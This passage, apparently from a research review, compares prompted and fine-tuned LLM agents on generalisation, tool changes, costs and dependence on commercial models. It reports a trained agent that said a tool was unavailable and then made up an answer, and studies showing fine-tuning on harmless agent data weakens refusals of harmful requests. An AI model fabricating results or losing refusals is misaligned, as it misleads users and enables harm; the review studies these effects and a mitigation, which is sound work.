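| No agent training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

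Let $S_{ij}$ be the score in environment $j$ after training in environment $i$, and $b_j$ the score before training. The average gains are

$$G_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}(S_{ii}-b_i), \qquad G_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i\neq j}(S_{ij}-b_j).$$

The 3B model gained an average of 50.7 points in held-in environments and 3.3 in held-out ones. The 7B model gained 41.5 and 3.4. For both models, the held-out gain was less than a tenth of the held-in gain. Individual held-out results varied a lot, with 28 of the 40 scores rising and 12 falling. The conference version of *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* describes this transfer as "unstable", while the earlier version used the word "weaker".

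Agents generalised far better within an environment. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones according to how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. Training that model on only an environment's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 in WebShop and from 21.4 to 89.7 in ALFWorld. The model evidently learned how each environment works and could use this on harder tasks there.

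Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, the best transfer between environments. Before training, the model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search bar and then struggled to navigate the results. Afterwards, it searched for the key details. Both environments require this skill, which probably matters more for transfer than how similar their content is.

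BabyAI was the easiest environment to improve in without training there, with an average gain of 10.6 points for the 7B model. ALFWorld was the hardest, with an average loss of 1.4 points. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent that has learned another set of commands gets little information about what it did wrong.

### Why BabyAI training hurt in the shop

After training on BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, but WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues examined individual attempts and concluded that the agent had come to rely on the list during training and struggled to find a valid action without it.

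Dependence on the list is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it by training on BabyAI with the list removed. If it were the whole explanation, the same BabyAI training should also have lowered the smaller 3B model's WebShop score, but that score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

Their second round of experiments further supports the idea that something about BabyAI interferes with shopping. They took models already trained in one environment and trained them in another. BabyAI training cut the WebShop score of a model trained on TextCraft from 38.3 to 23.0, but a model trained on WebShop itself still scored 86.4 there after BabyAI training. So BabyAI training damaged shopping ability that had transferred from another environment but left ability learned on WebShop intact.

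### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was on TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA.

They also say that the second round of training matched or exceeded training in the second environment alone. But in their final scores, the agent did worse in the second environment than one trained only there in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average difference over all 20 was a loss of 2.3 points. That loss is small, though, and someone who wants one agent for two environments could reasonably accept it.

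Training in two environments improved generalisation to the other three only slightly more than training in one. The average gain in unseen environments was 3.8 points across all pairs, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. The order of training mattered for some pairs. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order, perhaps because BabyAI gives more helpful feedback and is easier to start with.

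They also trained a model on a mixture of all five environments. It did well in all of them, about as well as a model trained on the five one after another. This is the obvious approach for a builder who knows where the agent will work, but it leaves no new environment for testing whether a broader mixture generalises.

### When other environments get worse

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory). Of the 18 held-out scores they report, 16 fell, and the average across all 18 dropped by about 6 points.

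Some of this decline was forgetting. The untrained Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its scores there could hardly have fallen. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models, one with a short round of reinforcement learning on WebShop and the other with imitation training on ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. When the first model was then trained on ALFWorld, it lost much of what it had just learned, and its WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. Only seven of the 18 scores come from environments in which the starting model had no agent training. Five of those also fell, including a drop from 25.8% to 10.8% on ALFWorld after more WebShop training, but two rose slightly.

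Xi and colleagues found small average gains and Liu and colleagues found losses, perhaps because the two studies used different backbones and starting points. Neither study suggests that training in one environment produces a generally capable agent.

Liu and colleagues then looked for what makes a good training environment. Training on Sokoban and ScienceWorld lowered scores in other environments the least, even though Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. Both describe each state at length and take many steps. ALFWorld has the shortest descriptions and lowered scores the most. With only four environments, many other differences could explain this ranking, so the team tested description length directly by adding irrelevant details during training, such as a monitor in the house showing a shopping page. Scores in the other environments were 2.8 points higher on average than after ordinary training,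 but all but one were still lower than before training.

Written reasoning sometimes made a bigger difference. A model trained on ALFWorld with a thought before each action scored 30.5% on WebShop, while one trained without thoughts scored 1.0%, though it had improved nearly as much on ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained without thoughts learns shortcuts that work only in the training environment. However, training on WebShop without thoughts gave better results on Sokoban than training with them.

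The imitation training protected against later forgetting in the environments it covered, but it made performance on Sokoban, which it left out, more likely to drop. After reinforcement learning on WebShop, the Sokoban score of the model without imitation training barely changed, while that of the model with it fell from 14.1% to 9.0%.

### Changed tools and unexpected feedback

An agent can also stay in a familiar setting while its tools change. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial world of address lookups and calculations to test this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples, using imitation for one version and reinforcement learning for another, until both did very well under normal conditions. They then changed one thing at a time. Four of the changes were especially difficult:

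- A familiar tool keeps its name, but its new description forbids using it.
- A tool replies that it is obsolete and names a replacement.
- Two tools swap places, so that the agent now needs the output of the second before it can call the first.
- A necessary tool fails for good, with no alternative, so the agent should say that it can't do the task.

The first three rows below show how many points of accuracy each model lost compared with its own score under normal conditions. The last row shows how often each model correctly refused.

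| Change | Before training | After imitation training |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool | −29.8 | −50.4 |
| Replacement tool | −8.5 | −45.3 |
| Reversed order | −8.5 | −28.0 |
| Correct refusals | 12.2% | 0.2% |

These drops show that much of what the trained model had learned was tied to the original tools, but not that it ended up less accurate than the untrained model, since its normal score was higher to begin with. In the replacement test, it often treated the message about the obsolete tool as a successful result and continued with its old plan. It had trained only on trajectories in which every tool worked, so training had never rewarded it for reading the tools' replies carefully.

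The agent trained with reinforcement learning was more robust. It followed messages about replacement tools and relied less on familiar names, but it also did badly when the order of the tools changed. In the refusal test, it often wrote that the tool was unavailable but then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues point out that training rewarded it for answering solvable problems, which gave it no incentive to learn to stop. Both versions coped well with superficial changes, such as results arriving as a table instead of structured data.

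Adding disturbances to 30% of the imitation trajectories cut the losses on the first three tests to between 4 and 10 points and raised correct refusals to 99.6%. The disturbances included unexpected replies, permanent failures and reworded tool names. Some of the improvement is closer to training for the test, because the added trajectories included obsolete tools and fatal errors. The reversed-order test is better evidence, because its loss fell from 28.0 points to 9.8 even though none of the disturbances reversed the order of tools.

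### Continued pre-training as a third route

Jiang and colleagues think fine-tuning comes too late to give a model broad abilities. For *Hephaestus*, they instead continued pre-training Llama-3-8B on a corpus that mixed 103 billion tokens of agent data with code and general text in roughly equal parts. They collected the agent data from the documentation of over 1,400 public APIs and trajectories in more than 60 public repositories, then searched the web for similar pages. A small classifier cut the retrieved text from about 200 billion tokens to 80 billion, but it was fairly loose and accepted, for example, a page on how to listen to a radio station.

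They then fine-tuned the model on conversations, tool calls and agent trajectories, and fine-tuned an ordinary Llama-3-8B on the same data for comparison. This is the best-controlled experiment in the paper, because the two models differ only in the extra pre-training. The function-calling scores come from versions 2 and 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model writes correct calls to tools. Version 3 adds tasks that take several turns.

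| Model | AgentBench | Function calling, v3 | Function calling, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| With extra pre-training | 1.87 | 22.1 | 25.2 |
| With fine-tuning | 2.07 | 48.5 | 62.1 |
| With both | 2.29 | 50.6 | 70.8 |

Extra pre-training alone more than tripled the AgentBench score, but fine-tuning alone raised it slightly more. Adding the extra pre-training to fine-tuning raised the score by only 0.22. The model with both scored higher than the one with fine-tuning alone in only two of AgentBench's six environments, databases and household tasks, and slightly lower in the other four. It also did better on multi-turn function-calling tasks, though both scores were low (9.6% compared with 2.6%).

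The pre-training took 11 days on 128 data-centre chips, and the fine-tuning took less than 12 hours on 16 chips. The pre-training therefore used more than 170 times as much computing for a smaller improvement. A developer could use the same pre-training for many agents, but someone building only one would have little reason to start with it.

AgentBench may also not fully count as unseen for this model. Jiang and colleagues excluded the benchmark's own data from training and found no matching strings. But their pre-training data includes the AgentTuning trajectories, which come from the same six environments as AgentBench, and trajectories they collected by running agents in ALFWorld. Both models' fine-tuning data also draws on the AgentTuning set. AgentBench therefore mostly measures performance on new instances of tasks the model had practised. The comparison between the two fine-tuned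 models is still informative, but it isn't good evidence for the paper's claim about new tasks and environments.

Broader data seems to help. When the researchers left out the web pages they had retrieved, the final model's score on version 2 of the function-calling test fell from 70.8 to 49.9.

### Specialists on each other's tests

Jiang and colleagues also compared their model with three that other developers had fine-tuned for agent work.

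| Model | AgentBench | Function calling, v3 | Function calling, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hephaestus-8B | 2.29 | 51.6 | 70.8 |
| AgentLM-7B | 2.36 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| ToolACE-8B | 1.48 | 58.2 | 91.4 |
| Groq-8B-Tool-Use | 1.27 | 30.4 | 89.1 |

The paper reports Hephaestus's score on version 3 as 50.6 in one place and 51.6 in another. Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models excel at the tasks they were trained on but do poorly on others. AgentLM looks like the most extreme case, with the best AgentBench score and by far the worst function-calling score.

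But AgentLM was trained on AgentBench's own environments, so its 2.36 is a held-in result. It is also built on Llama 2, though Jiang and colleagues describe all the rival models as fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They give no function-calling score for Llama 2, so AgentLM may have been no better at function calling before its agent training. Its score of 16.7 is about what the raw Llama-3-8B got while writing almost no correct calls, and AgentLM may not have produced the format that the test accepts. The score therefore shows that AgentLM couldn't do the new task, but doesn't show that agent training caused the failure.

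Groq-8B-Tool-Use allows a fairer comparison, because the paper also gives scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tool training raised the score on version 2 of the function-calling test from 59.6 to 89.1, but lowered it from 35.8 to 30.4 on the newer version 3 and from 1.51 to 1.27 on AgentBench.

Agent training can also weaken a model's other abilities. Training on agent data alone cut Llama 2 7B's general score by about two thirds. ToolACE-8B solved 62% of the GSM8K mathematics problems and 39% of the HumanEval programming exercises, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 80% and 65%. Hephaestus solved 69% and 37%, almost the same as Llama-3-8B with matching fine-tuning, so the extra pre-training did no further harm. Both scored below Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probably because Meta used much better fine-tuning data. A builder who starts from a well-trained commercial or open model risks losing more ability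 than one who starts from a raw model.

### Training an agent to use past runs

The methods so far try to put a general skill into the weights. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, trained a narrower skill, making use of examples in the prompt. They kept a bank of recorded trajectories and gave each one an embedding $e_i$, much as Voyager does for its skills. For a new task with description $q$, the harness computes an embedding $\phi(q)$ and picks the $K$ closest trajectories:

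$$(\tau^1, \ldots, \tau^K) = \underset{i}{\operatorname{arg\,top}K}\;\; \phi(q)\cdot e_i.$$

It adds these to the prompt before the agent starts. The main experiments used $K=2$.

To test new types of task, they divided the task types in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld into an easy group for training and a hard group for testing. They then compared four versions of each backbone: a prompted one with retrieved trajectories, a fine-tuned one without them, the same fine-tuned model with retrieval added afterwards, and a model that also had retrieved trajectories in its prompt throughout training. These are the success rates on ALFWorld's hard types:

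| Backbone | Prompted with retrieval | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, retrieval added later | Trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 54.1% | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |

With every backbone, ordinary fine-tuning did worst on the hard types and training with retrieval did best. The models with ordinary fine-tuning still completed 62% to 99% of the easy types, and training with retrieval mostly did about as well on those. On ScienceWorld the pattern was similar but weaker, with 30% to 42% on the hard types for three backbones and no improvement for Gemma.

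The bank included expert trajectories for the hard types, so the agents with retrieval had examples in the prompt of types absent from the training data. The fine-tuned model without retrieval had no such examples. The large gap between the last two columns is more informative, because both versions had the same examples in the prompt. A model trained with retrieved examples seems to learn which parts to reuse, a choice that prompted agents with mismatched exemplars get wrong.

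Ferraz and colleagues found that the method still worked well with only five example trajectories for each hard type, or with trajectories from a larger language model that made more mistakes. With Ministral, they also put the agent's failed attempts at all 61 hard ALFWorld tasks in the bank and let it try again. It did substantially better without any change to its weights. The same procedure made results worse on ScienceWorld, so learning from failure this way is not yet dependable.

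### The two kinds of agent at each degree of novelty

Several of these studies tested a prompted and a fine-tuned agent on the same backbone, which allows a direct comparison for most degrees of "unseen".

| What is new | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance: ALFWorld's standard test games | 83.6% | 94.1% | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Task type: both have experience of easy types only | 11.5% | 34.4% | Ministral 3-8B |
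| Task type: the prompt has examples of the right type | 47.5% | 34.4% | Ministral 3-8B |
| Environment: average over 20 pairs | 37.4% | 40.8% | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Interface: a tool names its replacement | Loses 8.5 points | Loses 45.3 points | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Environment: ARC-AGI-3 | Up to 100% | No comparable test | Different backbones |

The first three rows come from Ferraz and colleagues. On new instances, fine-tuned agents do better than prompted ones, though a prompted agent with retrieved trajectories comes fairly close. On new types of task, the result depends on which recorded trajectories the builder has. If they are all of other types, training on them works better than putting a couple in the prompt. If the builder has two examples of the right type, putting those in the prompt works better than training on the other types and takes far fewer resources.

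The fourth row averages the results of Xi and colleagues, where fine-tuning's small advantage could disappear with a better prompt or another backbone. The prompted agent was the model without fine-tuning, and nobody had tried to improve its instructions. The fifth row, from Lv and colleagues, compares how much performance each agent lost, so it shows which agent's performance was more fragile but not which agent was more accurate.

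The strongest results in new environments are on ARC-AGI-3 and come from prompted agents. But the backbones of those agents had already had extensive agent training, so the results don't show what prompting can do without it. None of these studies fine-tuned such a backbone in a few environments and compared it with the original in new ones, and none gave prompting and fine-tuning the same preparation for a new environment. A fair test would fine-tune a model in four environments, use an optimiser such as GEPA to improve the original model's prompt in the same four, and run both agents in a fifth.

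## Dependence on commercial models

The agents that did best on ARC-AGI-3 all ran on models that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic own and serve over the internet. The owner can change the price, the terms or the model itself, and the agent's builder has little control over this. *Hephaestus* mentions commercial models in its criticism of prompting. But builders can also prompt open-weight models and fine-tune closed ones, and prompting itself accounts for more of some kinds of dependence than of others.

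| Dependence | What the builder doesn't control | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the provider keeps offering the model, and to whom | Renting a model, closed or open |
| Stability | When the model's behaviour changes | Renting a model, plus any prompt that suits only one version |
| Cost | The price of each token | Renting a model, plus the length of the prompt |
| Inspection | Whether outsiders can study the weights or confirm which model ran | Closed weights, and renting |
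| Permission | What the builder may do with the model and its outputs | The owner's terms, for closed and open models alike |

Prompting itself worsens only the problems of stability and cost. The other problems depend on who owns the weights and whose computers run them. Many builders who choose an open-weight model still rent it from a hosting company, so they still have much of the dependence they hoped to avoid.

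### Losing access

Providers sometimes cut off customers. In September 2026 OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor, a coding tool, after SpaceX bought it, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI cited earlier breaches of its terms by Elon Musk's businesses. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, which competes with the closed providers, points to Anthropic cutting off another coding tool, Windsurf, while building its own coding tool. Both Cursor and Windsurf compete with their suppliers' products, so the risk is probably much lower for an agent that doesn't, such as one that books courier collections.

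Model retirement affects far more people, and published research gives a good record of it. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) searched 74,029 papers on language technology for the models they used. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that its provider had since deprecated (marked for withdrawal). About a third used one that no longer ran, and in 1,348 papers none of the closed models still ran. The true numbers may be higher, because nearly a third of the mentions were too vague to match to a dated version.

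*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that 42% of the model mentions it studied involved a model that had retired by publication or was due to retire within two years. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lasted only 16 months, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement.

Once a provider retires a commercial model, nobody can rerun the experiments that used it, though their findings may still be true. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes an attempt to rerun software engineering studies that used commercial models. Only five were fit for a rerun, and none of their results could be fully reproduced. Five studies are too few to separate the effect of model retirement from the effects of missing code or ordinary randomness.

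Open weights keep a model usable only if someone still runs it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that its own experiment stopped working when the host retired Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The paper concludes that nobody can re-examine those results, which seems too pessimistic, since anyone with suitable hardware can run the published weights. After OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, whose weights are not public, the researchers Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study.

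### How much a rented model changes

The best-known study of drift, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the study also found that a single version gave a different answer when asked again only 3% to 7% of the time. Because the two versions had separate names, the study shows how much an upgrade can change, not that a provider secretly altered a model.

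The same paper cites a 2026 test in which Kirgis and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name was an alias, which the provider can point at newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that all nine providers they examined also offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each alias currently refers to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind `deepseek-chat` several times since May 2024 without changing the name. Using a dated name should avoid such upgrades until the provider retires that version.

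Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested whether rented models really stay the same. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) and asked for one token back, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared each window with the next:

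$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two windows. A jump in $S$ far beyond its usual variation counted as a suspected change. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none to OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Open-weight models made up most of the sample, but they also changed more often. If we count all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure as closed, hosted open models changed about 1.1 times per year of tracking and closed ones about 0.3 times. Some of these changes may be new hardware or software with little effect on an agent, and no provider confirmed what had happened. Still, running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model with fixed software guarantees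 stability, which renting one clearly doesn't.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that an unannounced update can make a model less accurate, cause it to refuse requests it used to accept, and break its structured output. Broken output can stop an agent completely, because the harness can't parse the reply. The paper recommends writing down what the model must do and testing each update against those rules before adopting it. This works only if the old version is still available during testing.

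### What outsiders can inspect

None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety evaluation. Six have terms that restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage independent tests. Closed weights also rule out much of the research on how models work. Petrov and colleagues, for example, needed access to the internals of their networks to study how a prefix changes attention.

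Open weights make that kind of research possible, but they seldom come with the training data. A company that builds on them also relies on the original developer's documentation. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a guide, a significant change uses about a third of the original training compute. According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, ordinary fine-tuning almost certainly uses far less, so most of the obligations stay with the original developer.

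### Moving a prompt to another model

When a provider retires a model or raises its price, the builder of a prompted agent can give the same prompt to another model. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, measured how well this works. They used six optimisers to improve a one-sentence instruction for solving chess puzzles, then took the best prompts from seven models and tried them unchanged on others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

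The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved its own model more than any other prompt did, but it made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, improved all seven others by up to 3.1 points. So a large gain on one model is a poor guide to how well a prompt will work on others. Flash Lite's best prompts consisted mostly of worked examples, which may suit other models less than general chess advice does.

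Other results are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that, on a test of whether one statement follows from another, prompts optimised with GEPA for one of 11 models lowered accuracy on the others by 1.4 points on average. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cuts prompts down to the shortest version that still works on one model. Most of these shortened prompts also worked on other models, but one shortened for a Qwen model failed on all five others. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), replacing an agent's underlying model changed how often it followed its instructions by only 0.7 to 3.3 points.

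Ordinary instructions should therefore carry over to a new model fairly well, but closely tuned prompts will probably need more work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes moving a business application called Tursio from GPT-4 to newer models, which needed more explicit instructions. The prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and the move took significant effort even with a set of tests made for the purpose.

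A fine-tuned agent is harder to move to another model than a prompted one. A LoRA adapter generally works only on the model it was trained for, so the builder has to train again, although the old trajectories may still be useful. If the builder fine-tuned a closed model, the new weights usually stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can retire them along with the original model.

### Trajectories from a commercial teacher

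An agent built by fine-tuning an open-weight model can run without a commercial provider, but training it often still depends on one. FireAct, AgentLM and Samoyed were all trained largely on trajectories generated by GPT-4. They can do the tasks they were trained on without GPT-4, but training them on a new task the same way would require GPT-4 or a successor, at the price and terms that apply then. A builder can avoid this by using an open-weight teacher model or reinforcement learning.

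OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. A small agent that books courier collections hardly competes with either company, but a coding agent might, since both companies sell one. The restriction is usually less of a concern for prompted agents, which use the outputs to complete tasks rather than to train a model.

The same issue has become a dispute between governments. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). According to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), distillation is common and not illegal in itself. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official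 called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese AI development told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

If the accusation is right, a builder who uses one of these open-weight models still benefits indirectly from commercial ones. If American companies manage to block distillation, the downloaded weights will keep working, but their successors may improve more slowly.

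### Licences and supply of open-weight models

Open weights come with licence terms too. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Willison (2026) notes that the licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, goes further and requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. According to Interconnected, these are companies that resell the model as a cloud service and have more than \$20 million in yearly revenue. It isn't obvious whether selling an agent built on Kimi K3 counts as reselling the model, so a builder above that revenue threshold would need legal advice.

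The supply of new models is also uncertain. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to reach chips they couldn't import. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

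A shortage of chips also affects customers who rent from Moonshot. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops \$100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that after Kimi K2.5 launched early in 2026, the company had so little spare capacity that some businesses offered tens of millions of dollars in commitments and prepayments for priority. Because the model's weights are open, these customers could at least look for another host.

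### What companies have saved by switching

Intercom replaced a commercial model, GPT-4.1, with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model for one narrow task in its customer-service agent, Fin. The model rewrites the customer's message as a clear, standard question before Fin searches for an answer. Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, for *How Intercom Cut \$250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*. Reid thought the cost of using GPT-4.1 for this task "could have been like a quarter million dollars a month", though he didn't remember exactly. The switch saved nearly all of it. The task is close to an ideal case for fine-tuning because it is simple and Fin performs it constantly.

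The gross margin of Harvey, which sells an agent for legal work, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, according to Bloomberg's reporting, which Constantin summarises. As use of its agents surged, the cost of serving customers rose from about 50 cents to \$1.50 for every dollar of revenue. In August Harvey released Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 that it had trained further. Its margin became positive again after that launch and other changes to how it used AI.

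Tenet may not deserve most of the credit, because Harvey calls it a research preview and still plans to bring the work into production. By Harvey's account, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, each with a set of client documents and a list of points that good work should cover. An open-weight Kimi model graded the attempts, and the reward slightly favoured concise documents. Training took about 150 high-end chips for two months. At an assumed \$5 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly a million dollars, excluding payments to the legal experts who helped to make the data.

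Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi K3 on Harvey's own benchmark. The 9-percentage-point gain implies a rise from about 10% to a little under 20%, so Tenet still failed at least one requirement on most tasks. On a related set of contract tasks, the gain was 2 points, equivalent to one task in a set of 50. Tenet also did better than Kimi K3 on other companies' tests, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement in legal work.

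For the wider market, the best figures come from Vercel, a company whose gateway passes developers' requests to many different models. In August 2026 open-weight models handled 56% of its tokens but received only 14% of estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. The average closed-model token therefore cost

$$\frac{0.86/0.44}{0.14/0.56} \approx 7.8$$

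times as much as the average open-model token. This doesn't mean that switching would cut a builder's bill to an eighth. Developers probably send easier work to cheap models, and a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts to finish the same task.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. DeepSeek alone accounted for 22.6% of all tokens, so much of the growth came from one company's models. The volume may also come from relatively few customers. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in June.

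### Why builders stay with commercial models

The strongest reason for depending on commercial models is capability, since the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Anthropic's Opus model for the hardest tasks. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but the claim fits Harvey's practice of sending each task to whichever model suits it. Gillin (2026) likewise found in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that businesses are matching models to tasks and still using frontier ones.

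A prompted agent can also benefit from a better commercial model as soon as one appears. The builder changes the model's name, runs the tests and adjusts the prompt where necessary, with no retraining. Testing can still be a large job. When Intercom moved Fin from GPT to Claude Sonnet, it compared the two models over millions of real interactions. Tests on old conversations can't show how customers react to a change in response speed, and Reid found that slower replies can make customers more likely to consider a question resolved, perhaps because the agent seems to have worked harder.

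Running an open-weight model also has drawbacks. Managers in Kulp (2026), *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, mention the work of choosing, hosting and evaluating a model, and doubts about whether customers would accept a Chinese one. Commercial providers have also released cheaper models, which have helped customers limit their bills, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. For an agent with little traffic, the savings from switching may never cover the cost of the engineers' time.

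### Fine-tuning and refusals

The makers of commercial models train them to refuse harmful requests, and many also run separate filters on inputs and outputs. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so the trained refusals remain, though a badly written prompt can make them less reliable. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can weaken the refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found this effect with ordinary, harmless training data in both an open-weight model and a closed one fine-tuned through its provider.

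Agent training seems to have the same effect. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless agent tasks became more likely to carry out harmful ones and less likely to refuse, possibly because successful trajectories nearly always show an agent doing what the user asked. Similarly, the agent that Lv and colleagues trained only on successes almost never refused an impossible task.

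Hahm and colleagues got an agent to refuse harmful requests more often, without retraining it, by adding a short piece of text to the start of its replies. The agent still did ordinary tasks well. Builders can also include refusals in the training data, and should test for them again after every round of training. People who run a downloaded model have to supply any outside filters themselves.
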